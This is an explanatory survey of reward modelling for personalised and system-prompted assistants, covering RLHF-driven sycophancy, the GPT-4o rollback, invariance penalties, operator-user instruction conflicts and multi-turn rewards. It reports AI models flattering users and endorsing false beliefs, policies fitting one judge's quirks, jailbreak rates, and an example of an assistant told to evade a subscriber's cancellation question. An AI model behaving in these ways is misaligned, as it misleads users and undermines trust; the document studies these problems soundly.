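Rewarding only the final preference made the model's verdicts more accurate but its stated reasons less accurate. The probe's reward improved both, but a third of the verdicts were still wrong. The two measures of the reasons are approximate, because a language model converted the annotators' feedback into reference criteria and matched the stated reasons against them.

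A model could assess every criterion correctly and still choose a response because it is longer. P-Check avoids this problem by computing its reward directly from the criterion scores, and its generator can't tailor the criteria to a favoured response because it isn't given the responses. But the judge scores all the criteria together, so its overall impression of a response could affect each score. In both examples that Seo and Lee print, one response scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. An overall impression could explain this pattern, but so could one response really being better in every way.

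P-GenRM is more exposed to this problem because it has the responses as input when it writes the rubric. Its reward for covering the user's stated preferences doesn't depend on whether each score fits its criterion. A developer could score each criterion in a separate call, as the probe does, and add up the results with fixed weights, so that the final reward depends only on those scores. However, a six-item checklist would then need six calls per response.

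## Limiting what context may change

A reward model can apply its criteria faithfully and still reward the wrong things. The methods for inferring a user's tastes train a model to predict which answers that user will choose. If she tends to choose answers that agree with her or praise her work, the model predicts her choices better by rewarding agreement and praise. The training objective doesn't distinguish these tendencies from a taste for short answers. More context lets the model reward agreement more specifically. If it receives her political views, it can learn to reward those particular opinions, whereas without them it might learn only to reward an agreeable tone.

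User context can also introduce stereotypes. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that a system with little data about someone may infer the rest from their demographics, their location or people who resemble them. They cite earlier research in which a model took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

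OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

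Nothing in this account suggests that the reward depended on who the user was, so the rollback isn't a direct test of a context-conditioned reward model. OpenAI adds that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. The case is still relevant because personalised reward models often learn from the same kind of data, users' approval of the answers they receive.

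### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an assistant agree more often with false beliefs. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the policy agrees with it 30% of the time. The ideal policy after training weights each response by exp(r/β). If β is 1 and agreeing responses score one point higher than corrections, the new rate of agreement is

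0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%

If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14%. When agreement scores one point higher, a policy that initially agreed 1% of the time would rise to only 2.7%, so training has little effect where the policy already corrects the user reliably. When scores vary within each group, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

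Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on those prompts as N grew, and reduced it on the others. The reward models had no user profile. The user's belief was in the conversation itself, so removing profiles would not have prevented the problem.

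In the theory, the problem comes from annotators who favour whatever position the user takes. Balancing a dataset between two sides of a debate doesn't remove this bias, because annotators can reward agreement on both sides. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, since a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the annotator picked the better one or the more agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues also find that the bias persists with unlimited data, but in their theory its direction depends on who makes the comparisons.

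They conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts than when trained on independent annotators' ratings, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer answers that share it. Personalised reward models rely on users' own ratings, which Kirk and colleagues list as a benefit, since the person who wrote a request is best placed to judge whether the answer met it. Both could be right, because users' own ratings could be better evidence of what they wanted but worse evidence of what is true.

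### Counterfactual invariance

One way to limit the influence of a factor is to require that changing it, and nothing else, leaves the reward the same. This property is called counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define it as

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the factor had the value z. For example, if the factor is an applicant's gender in a question about a loan, each possible answer must keep the same score when the gender changes.

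Because only the gaps between scores affect preferences, a weaker condition is enough when the factor is part of the context:

r(x, z, A) − r(x, z, B) = r(x, z′, A) − r(x, z′, B)

Checking invariance directly requires examples that differ only in the factor. These are hard to obtain for a property such as length, because nobody can say exactly what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a consequence of invariance, which is that the scores must be statistically independent of the factor. They sort the training examples into bins by the value of the factor and add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between bins:

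loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all the responses in each bin. The conditional version compares preferred responses with preferred ones and rejected responses with rejected ones, so it still allows a factor to be more common among good answers.

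Scores can be statistically independent of a user attribute and still change when that attribute changes. Suppose answers A and B score 0 and 1 when the user is a woman, and 1 and 0 when the user is a man. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the penalty is zero, but B scores higher for women and A scores higher for men.

### Results of causal reward modelling

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with and without the penalty, then used each to train a policy based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows how those policies behaved in three experiments.

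| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 answers said "Yes, you are right" | Discrimination score (lower is better) | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.121 | 74% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% | 0.084 | 59% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% | 0.058 | 88% |

The sycophancy experiment shows only that the penalty can stop a policy from overusing a phrase, not whether it would stop the policy from endorsing a false belief. The researchers added "Yes, you are right" to their training data, placing it in the preferred response 80% of the time. But the user in their prompts suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true.

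The discrimination experiment is closer to the problem of user context. Its test questions include, for example, whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant, and the score measures how much those attributes affect the decision. Both penalties lowered the average score, but the conditional one increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264 when the prompt only implied it. In the film-review experiment, where the policy classified reviews as positive or negative, the conditional penalty reduced reliance on irrelevant topics the most but lowered accuracy by 15 points.

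Later methods try to remove a bias without losing as much useful information. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the MMD penalty can over-constrain the reward. They train a small classifier to predict an unwanted attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model's loss increases when those representations help the classifier predict the attribute.

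They added the same agreeable phrase to 40% of their training data, putting it in the preferred response 70% of the time. When they added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair, their reward model still chose the better one 88.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary model. They didn't compare it with the causal reward model, whose code was not public. Length was a subtler bias that they hadn't introduced themselves, and its correlation with the reward fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

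*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds two kinds of response pairs to the training data: pairs that differ mainly in one quality that should matter, and pairs labelled as ties. Some ties pair two answers with a question that neither addresses, which trains the reward model not to score answers higher for bullet points, for instance, when the content is irrelevant.

Direct counterfactuals are much easier to create for written context than for length. A developer can change "I vote Labour" to "I vote Conservative" in a profile, keep both responses as they are, and penalise any change in the gap between their scores. This would detect the reversal between men and women that the MMD penalty misses.

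### Choosing which factors may matter

Making a reward model invariant to a legitimate goal would defeat the purpose of conditioning on it, since the two students writing about pizza needed different essays. The developer has to specify which factors are irrelevant, because no penalty can identify them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the "true" causes in their framework are those that the person using it believes to be true.

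The same factor can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. A patient's sex shouldn't affect her priority for a transplant, but it may affect which drugs are safe for her. A user's political views might reasonably influence which examples an answer uses, but not the unemployment figures it reports. A developer must therefore decide what each factor may change, as well as which factors to permit.

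Kirk and colleagues separate these decisions for personalised assistants in general. They would leave tone and style almost entirely to the user, allow political opinions to vary within limits, and require some answers on contentious topics to present several viewpoints. A user could have a rude assistant but not a racist one. They propose three tiers of rules:

- The model's provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal.
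- The provider, or the business that builds an application on the model, may add its own restrictions and requirements.
- Users set their preferences within those limits.

The mandatory tier would not prevent flattery, because telling someone their mistaken belief is correct is usually legal. A rule that protects accuracy would have to come from the provider or the business.

### Three ways to impose a limit

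The simplest limit is to withhold the context. A reward model might receive a user's reading level but not her religion, and anyone can confirm this by inspecting the input. Evidence from assistants gives this approach some support. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with and without memories of earlier conversations, looking for irrelevant personal references, repetition and excessive agreement. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%.

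The comparison favours assistants without memory, since they have no personal details to misuse, but they also can't personalise anything. Hu and colleagues tried filtering or compressing the memories instead, which brought limited improvements and often made personalisation worse. Withholding personal information also fails when the request reveals the same information. A reward model can detect the user's opinion in "Why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" without a profile.

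A developer can instead leave the context in the input and penalise its influence. The invariance penalties do this for a whole factor, while Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower correction that subtracts λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, a λ of 1 would return it to 30%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents an increase in agreement, but they didn't test it in training. The correction doesn't reduce the original 30%. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, or the policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

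The remaining option is to let context affect tone and detail but not factual correctness. One simple design splits the reward into two parts:

r(x, z, y) = c(x, y) + s(x, z, y), with s between 0 and 1

The correctness score c doesn't depend on the user's profile. The style score s does, but its range is limited, so it can change the gap between two responses by at most one point. If a true answer scores more than a point higher than a false one on correctness, no profile can reverse their order.

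### How expertise changes an answer

Suppose someone in Britain asks, "Is it hotter in summer because the Earth is closer to the Sun?" The true answer is that the northern half of the Earth tilts towards the Sun in summer. A more technical version would include that the tilt is about 23.4 degrees, which raises the midday Sun and lengthens the day, and that the Earth is actually farthest from the Sun in early July. A technical but false answer might attribute the seasons to the roughly 7% variation in sunlight as the Earth's distance from the Sun changes. The 7% figure is correct, which makes the false answer more persuasive.

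In these invented scores, a true answer earns 3 for correctness and a false one earns 0. An answer at the right level for the reader earns 1 for style, and one at the wrong level earns 0.2.

| Answer | Correctness | Total for a beginner | Total for a physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Technical and true | 3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Plain and false | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Technical and false | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

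The reader's expertise determines which true answer comes first, while both false answers rank below the true ones. Suppose the physicist adds that she is sure distance is the cause. An unrestricted reward model that had learned to add 3.5 points for agreeing with experts would give the technical false answer 4.5 and rank it first. Under the split design, the style score could add at most 1 point even if it had learned to favour agreement, so a false answer could never reach the 3 points that every true answer starts with.

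The design depends on judging correctness reliably, which isn't possible for many questions. Correctness can also depend on the user's circumstances. The answer to "Am I old enough to drive?" depends on the user's age and location, so the correctness score needs both, though it should still ignore her opinion about the answer. Varying the amount of detail can also cause harm. A short answer for a confident user may contain no false statement and still mislead her by omitting a warning about a drug.

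### The case against withholding context

Supporters of conditioning reply that withholding context leaves the annotators' hidden assumptions in place and tends to serve the majority. Kirk and colleagues call this "implicit personalisation" to the people who supplied the ratings. They report that roughly 20 workers provided 80% of the data for one Anthropic project, and that five contractors provided half of the data for WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions using web searches. When someone asked WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it prioritized Western and American customs.

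Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a shared default to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit well if you have an average build. A bespoke suit fits better, but they acknowledge that the comparison has a limit and don't claim that a personalised model necessarily gives users what those users would consider, on reflection, to be in their best interest.

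The GPT-4o rollback can also be used to argue for conditioning. The flattery came from an update to the default personality that everyone shared, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". It proposed more personalisation, including a choice of several default personalities. Users could then ask openly for a warmer or blunter assistant, whereas training on thumbs ratings rewarded whatever pleased people in the moment. The standard of accuracy could stay the same whichever personality they chose.

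A harder objection from supporters of conditioning is that the fixed part of the split design can also contain hidden assumptions. Annotators who judge whether an answer is safe may picture a worried parent asking, and a nurse would then receive warnings she doesn't need, no matter how the style score adapts. Kirk and colleagues describe setting the limits as an inherently normative decision, and a limit in a widely used model affects every application built on that model.

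## System prompts, personas and conflicts between operator and user

Operators set their own limits in system prompts. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training assistants to follow such prompts, gives an example. The system prompt tells a chatbot to act like a supportive teacher, help students with the parts of speech, and never give answers, only questions that prompt students to check their work. A student who always forgets a couple of the eight parts of speech then asks what they are.

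An ordinary reward model would probably favour a reply that lists all eight. The list is correct, stays on topic and might sound like a teacher, but it breaks the rule against giving answers. A bare refusal follows the rule but doesn't help the student. A better reply might ask her which kind of word names a person or thing. A score for adherence therefore has to measure both whether the response respects the constraints, persona and permitted scope, and how well it serves the user within them.

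### Whose instructions come first

Unlike a user profile, which is evidence of what someone would like, a system prompt can contain instructions. When instructions conflict, the right score for a response depends on who gave them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with five levels of authority in the October 2025 edition.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
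|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or type of user, such as children | Root |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

Most researchers call the operator's standing instructions the system prompt, but OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and ranks the operator's instructions at the developer level. Quoted text, web pages and tool outputs have no authority by default.

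The assistant should ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one or has been replaced by a later one of equal priority, and follow the rest. Suppose an airline limits its assistant to bookings, and a passenger asks it to change her flight and write a guide to Lisbon. Only the guide conflicts with the airline's rule, so in the best response the assistant changes the flight and says that it can't help with the guide. A reward model that checked only the airline's rule would score a refusal of both requests just as high.

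Indirect evidence, such as the user's history, can override only guidelines. For example, a user's request that the assistant talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the default against swearing. A reward model that followed this order could use a profile inferred from past choices to adjust the reward for tone or format, but not to override an operator's explicit word limit.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts two user requests. A request to be roasted should generally override the default against abuse, because that default has less authority than the user. A hard rule that neither users nor developers can override prohibits helping someone make a bomb.

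These rules describe how assistants should behave, and OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests don't show whether a reward model applies the order of authority. A scalar reward model would have to learn from its training comparisons that "ignore the word limit" counts when it comes from the operator but not from the user.

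### Many system prompts for one request

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that open models adapted poorly to specific system prompts in early experiments. The researchers suspected this was because developers usually train such models with one generic prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant". So they built the Multifaceted Collection, which pairs each of about 66,000 requests with three different system prompts.

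GPT-4 Turbo started from 107 values grouped under style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each request, it wrote three new combinations of values, turned each into a system prompt and wrote a response to suit it. One request is for a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. One of the system prompts for this request describes a mentor who goes straight to code, shows several solutions and assumes a grasp of basic programming.

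To train a reward model, the researchers paired the response written for one system prompt with a response written for another. Both responses answer the same request and come from the same capable model, so general quality is a poor predictor of which one is labelled as preferred. However, each request has only one comparison, whereas the RPR data also include the reversed one.

The researchers used this reward model, Janus-RM, to choose the best of 64 responses from their seven-billion-parameter Janus assistants. They tested this method on Multifaceted Bench, a set of 921 pairs of system prompts and requests that human annotators had checked. GPT-4 Turbo graded the responses from 1 to 5. The average rose from 4.14 to 4.28 for one assistant, and from 4.24 to 4.31 for another that had already trained on preferences. No reward model had selected the baseline responses, so some of the gain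 may come from choosing generally better answers.

Other results suggest that general quality has a large effect on these grades. Janus's score fell only slightly when Lee and colleagues removed the system prompt at test time, even though the grading criteria still depended on it. System prompts mattered more in training, where adding them to the same tailored responses raised the average score from 4.01 to 4.17.

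The system prompts in the Multifaceted Collection express a user's own values and suit the request, so a reward model can't learn from this data what to do when the operator and the user want different things.

### Scoring the operator and the user separately

HIPO trains assistants on conflicts between system prompts and user requests. Its data contain 2,000 prompt-request pairs, half of which conflict. A prompted judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, provides the reward by scoring every response twice.

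To score compliance, the judge picks out up to three of the system prompt's most important requirements. It starts at 1.0 and typically subtracts 0.5 for a major violation and 0.1 for a minor one. To score utility, it ignores the system prompt and averages its scores for correctness, completeness, actionability and clarity. Chen, Luo and colleagues score compliance and utility in separate calls so that one score doesn't affect the other. They chose prompted judges because they think a trained reward model would need a prohibitively large dataset to handle such varied constraints.

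This design has two weaknesses. If a system prompt contains ten rules, the judge can miss violations of the seven it didn't pick. The utility judge isn't given the tutoring company's rules, so it will probably mark down a well-chosen question for not listing the parts of speech.

HIPO combines the compliance and utility scores by setting a minimum for compliance, which can rank responses differently from adding the scores. Suppose response A scores 0.5 for compliance and 0.95 for utility, while B scores 0.9 and 0.5. A has the higher total, 1.45 to 1.40, but if compliance must be at least 0.8, only B qualifies.

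Giving compliance more weight could also make B win, but the same weight would give the wrong result in other cases. With a weight of w on compliance, A totals 0.95 + 0.5w and B totals 0.5 + 0.9w, so B wins when w is above 1.125. Suppose response C scores 0.85 for compliance and 0.9 for utility, while D scores 1.0 and 0.75. Both meet the minimum, so C should win because it is more useful. C has the higher weighted sum only when w is below 1, so no fixed weight ranks both B above A and C above D.

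HIPO applies its minimum, τ, to the policy's average compliance:

maximise average utility − β × drift from the starting model, subject to average compliance ≥ τ

At each training step the reward is still a weighted sum, but the weight on compliance, λ, changes as training proceeds:

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (recent average compliance − τ))

When recent compliance is below τ, λ rises and the policy gets more reward for obeying the system prompt. When compliance is above τ, λ falls, possibly to zero, and utility counts for more. The researchers set τ to 0.7 and the step size η to 0.07, so a recent average of 0.5 raises λ by 0.014.

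Chen, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minimum on average compliance permits individual violations. If τ is 0.8, a policy could give response B three-quarters of the time and response A the rest, and its average compliance would be exactly 0.8.

HIPO also rescales both scores within each group of four responses to the same prompt, which removes information about how serious a violation is. If a group had only two responses, the more compliant one would get +1 and the other −1, whether their scores differed by 0.05 or 0.5.

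### What HIPO achieved

The table shows DeepSeek's scores for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the five models tested. Each cell gives compliance, then utility.

| Training | Conflicting requests | Compatible requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.35 |
| Imitating good examples | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.55 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.37 |
| Rewarding compliance only | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
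| Rewarding utility only | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.81 |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.58 |

Rewarding only compliance produced an assistant that was of little use, even when the request was compatible with the system prompt. HIPO had somewhat lower compliance but roughly double the utility. Across the five models, its compliance on conflicting requests ranged from 0.68 to 0.70 and its utility from 0.47 to 0.72, with the largest model scoring highest on utility.

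Violations can be common even with an average of 0.70. If every response were either perfect or contained one typical major violation, 60% would contain one.

Chen, Luo and colleagues also had three other judges score Qwen3-1.7B's responses, with both kinds of request combined.

| Training | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-4o | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.53 / 0.16 | 0.40 / 0.21 |
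| Imitating good examples | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Rewarding compliance only | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.57 / 0.04 | 0.55 / 0.13 |
| HIPO | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.44 |

All four judges scored HIPO higher than the untrained model on both compliance and utility. Its advantage over imitation was less clear, since Claude scored imitation higher on compliance and GPT-4o scored imitation higher on utility. None of the other judges scored HIPO's compliance as high as 0.7.

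The policy rewarded only for compliance ranked first for compliance when judged by DeepSeek, which had supplied its reward, but fifth of the eight methods tested when judged by GPT-4o. It seems to have learned DeepSeek's particular interpretation of compliance. Judges also agreed less about compliance than about utility. When two judges both had a preference between two test responses, they chose the same one 69–92% of the time for compliance and 81–95% for utility, depending on the pair of judges.

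HIPO also helped Qwen3-1.7B follow a system prompt written for a different purpose. On one set of jailbreak prompts, adding a system prompt about refusing harmful requests cut the jailbreak success rate from 42% to 23% for the HIPO model and from 48% to 31% for the untrained model. With this system prompt, the HIPO model refused 9% of harmless requests, while the model trained by imitation refused 28%.

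### Scoring a role and detecting violations

HIPO's rewards came from prompted judges, whereas *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model to check whether a recommendation assistant complied with its role. The assistant works on Meituan, a Chinese platform for services such as restaurants and hotels. Its responses must keep the assigned identity, stay within its scope, handle requests outside that scope as instructed and respect the company's constraints. They must also answer general questions directly, without forcing a recommendation on the user. These criteria describe a job, so results based on them may not carry over to fictional characters.

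The reward model also scores whether a response follows the required steps and format, obeys prohibitions, and meets standards for content and style. Because some kinds of violation were rare in the platform's real responses, the researchers used a language model to turn 2,000 fully compliant responses into 6,422 variants, each with one type of violation but otherwise much the same content. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write its reasons and score each response both overall and on each type of requirement.

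The table shows how often its scores matched the labels, with and without the synthetic violations in its training data. The last column shows how well human and model labels agreed on the synthetic data, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect).

| Requirement | Without synthetic violations (%) | With them (%) | Human–model agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 75.0 | 83.6 | 0.83 |
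| Process | 80.5 | 84.4 | 0.88 |
| Format | 60.9 | 71.9 | 0.82 |
| Content quality | 66.4 | 67.2 | 0.78 |
| Constraints | 83.6 | 88.3 | 0.89 |
| Style | 75.0 | 74.2 | 0.77 |
| Overall score | 57.0 | 72.7 | 0.66 |

Synthetic violations helped most with format and role, and hardly at all with content quality and style, which are more subjective.

The 83.6% for role is weaker evidence than it looks. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, with violations spread evenly across the six types, about 87% of responses would comply with any one type of requirement, so a model that never reported a role violation could score higher than 83.6%.

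The best prompted judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, matched the overall score 64.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-4.1 and 30.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 128 responses, which would mean the trained model beat LongCat by ten responses. A judge that didn't match the exact score may still have detected the violation. GPT-4.1 gave compliant responses an average of 4.53 and synthetic violations 2.19, so it distinguished them well on average even when it deducted the wrong number of points.

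When training the assistant, Zeng and colleagues applied compliance as a strict condition on every response:

reward = I × F × Q

Here, I is 1 if the response passes the instruction check and 0 if it fails, and F does the same for factual consistency. Q measures how relevant the recommendations are and how likely the user is to act on them. A response that fails either check gets no reward, however much the user would like it. HIPO doesn't guarantee this because its minimum applies only on average.

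The strict condition also has drawbacks. If all the responses to a request fail, they all score zero, and the policy can't learn which came closest to complying. The reward model's errors also matter more, because a single false alarm cancels the reward for a good response. Zeng and colleagues report that using all their rewards together improved the assistant's score for predicted user behaviour by 19%, but that score doesn't measure how often the assistant kept to its role.

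### When the operator's instruction works against the user

A bad system prompt can do more harm when a model follows it more strictly. Chen, Luo and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of the system prompt could make a HIPO-trained assistant spread misinformation or ignore harmless requests. They recommend strict access controls and careful audits. These measures protect an operator from intruders, but the operator's own system prompt could still harm users.

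OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to "be less competitive in an open market". But users can only reject a product for restrictions they notice, and the Model Spec acknowledges that users may not know the developer's instructions.

Suppose a streaming service instructs its assistant never to explain how to cancel and to offer a discount instead. A subscriber asks how to cancel. The scores below are invented.

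| Reply | Compliance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the discount and ignores the question | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Explains how to cancel | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Offers the discount and says it can't help with cancelling | 0.85 | 0.5 |

With a minimum compliance score of 0.8, the rule selects the reply in which the assistant admits it can't help. The subscriber doesn't get her answer, but she knows to look elsewhere. If the service also forbids the assistant to admit this, that reply's compliance score drops to 0.5. The only reply still above the minimum is the one that ignores her question, so the rule selects the least useful of the three.

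A developer could prevent this by adding a requirement that outranks the system prompt, for example that the assistant must always tell users when it can't help with a request. This would rule out the reply that ignores the question. Of the other two, the reply admitting that the assistant can't help is closer to the operator's instructions. The service could still decide what its assistant helps with, but it couldn't use the assistant to hide that limit.

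Someone has to decide which protections operators cannot override. OpenAI's root rules cover direct physical harm and breaking the law, so whether they would cover the cancellation case might depend on local consumer law. OpenAI also promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages but does not require businesses that build on its models to do the same.

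A minimum utility score would be a poor substitute for such protections. A judge that ignores the system prompt could give low scores to both the tutoring chatbot's question and the streaming service's evasion, because neither gives the user what she asked for. But the question helps the student learn, while the evasion keeps the subscriber paying for something she no longer wants. To distinguish them, a reward model has to assess how following the operator's instruction affects the user's interests.

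## Reward models that read the whole conversation

It may take several more turns to see whether a reply serves the user's interests. The tutoring chatbot's question about nouns was a good reply if the student went on to work out the other parts of speech, and a poor one if she gave up. A reward model that reads only as far as the question has to predict which will happen, while one that reads the finished conversation can score the question based on what the student did next.

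Earlier turns can reveal a user's tastes, but they also contain requests, corrections and answers that affect how good a reply is, whoever the user is.

### Three targets for the reward

Let h be the conversation up to and including the user's newest message, and let A and B be two possible replies. A reward for the latest reply uses the familiar formula with the history as its context:

P(A preferred to B | h) = σ(r(h, A) − r(h, B))

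Each training example needs one history, two replies and a choice between them. Collecting these examples takes annotators fairly little work, because they read the history once and compare two short texts.

A turn-by-turn reward scores each of the assistant's replies, m₁, m₂ and so on, given the history before it. To compare two conversations, C and C′, it adds up the scores:

P(C preferred to C′) = σ(Σ r(hⱼ, mⱼ) − Σ r(h′ⱼ, m′ⱼ))

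Training it directly takes a judgment on every turn, so a five-turn conversation needs five.

A conversation-level reward gives the whole exchange one score:

P(C preferred to C′) = σ(R(C) − R(C′))

The reward for a whole conversation doesn't have to be the sum of scores for each turn, so a conversation with four pleasant replies and a useless result can still score badly. Each training example needs two complete conversations that start from the same request, and one choice of which is better. Annotators have to read both in full, and their choice doesn't show which turn made the difference.

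Suppose someone asks for a week of dinner menus. The assistant could write them immediately, a reply that scores 7 on its own, or ask what the family doesn't eat, which scores 5. The family turns out to be vegetarian. Menus written immediately then have to be revised and end up scoring 4, while menus written after asking score 9. The turn-by-turn total below uses the final menus' score as the score of the assistant's second reply.

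| Target | Answers immediately | Asks first | Response rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reply | 7 | 5 | Immediate answer |
| Each turn, added up | 7 + 4 = 11 | 5 + 9 = 14 | Question |
| Whole conversation | 4 | 9 | Question |

The turn-by-turn total favours the question here, but it can also reward an assistant for prolonging the conversation. If fixing the immediate answer took three further replies worth 4 each, that approach would total 19 and win. Averaging the scores would correct this, giving the immediate answer 4.75 and the question 7. Training must also credit the question with the later reply's score, because if each reply earns only its own score, the immediate answer wins by 7 to 5.

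### Training pairs that differ over several turns

Most public preference data are suited to training reward models that score only the latest reply. In the Skywork dataset, which developers have used to train several leading reward models, most pairs have a single turn, and the pairs of longer conversations differ only in the last turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that such pairs give a reward model too little information about qualities that run through a conversation, such as consistency. Because human comparisons of long conversations are expensive, Li, Zhang and colleagues generate pairs of them automatically.

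Each preference pair starts from an existing conversation cut at a random turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues it twice, for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In the preferred version, the assistant simply replies to each user message. In the rejected version, the assistant first rewrites each message as a closely related but different request, then answers that request well. The transcript keeps only the user's original message. A user who asks how to freeze soup might therefore get good advice on reheating it, and every later reply would miss the user's request in a similar way.

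Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 from Skywork and trained a scalar reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They trained a baseline model on the Skywork pairs alone. Each reward model then selected an assistant's replies in three-turn conversations by Best-of-N, taking the highest-scoring of 2, 4 or 8 candidates at every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and judged the finished conversations, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations from the MUSIC model, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. On RewardBench, a test of mostly single-turn judgments, the MUSIC model's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 85.7% for the baseline, with the largest gain in reasoning.

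Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new training pairs, simulated the user and provided the reference judgments, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences rather than people's. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing against human judgments. Their training examples were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the results don't cover long conversations.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the baseline didn't get 31,000 extra ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement may come from more varied data rather than from contrasts over several turns. The rejected replies also all have the same kind of flaw, which a reward model could detect by comparing each reply with the message just before it. Such pairs may teach it little about noticing when an assistant contradicts something it wrote four turns earlier.

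### Human labels for turns and conversations

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. AI agents with image tools wrote both sides of the conversations. Annotators judged individual turns on four qualities, such as coherence with the context, and whole conversations on five, such as completeness and consistency of style.

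In some conversations, replies scored well individually but drifted in style or left out key steps, which turn-level labels alone would miss. Yet in judge models trained on the data, turn-level labels captured human preferences better than conversation-level labels. Preferences at each level could be used to predict those at the other, but predicting turn-level preferences from conversation-level ones was easier than the reverse. Chen, Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a user's overall aim is stable, while preferences about a single turn depend more on the immediate context. Judges trained on more of the early turns predicted later preferences better, though the benefit shrank for turns further ahead.

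The human labels also provide a check on AI judges. AI and human annotators agreed about 60% of the time on individual turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. In a separate benchmark of paired comparisons, five leading models averaged only 50–55% accuracy on both turns and conversations. These were prompted judges working with images, so the figures don't show how well Gemini judged the text conversations in the MUSIC experiment, but they do make human verdicts on those conversations more important.

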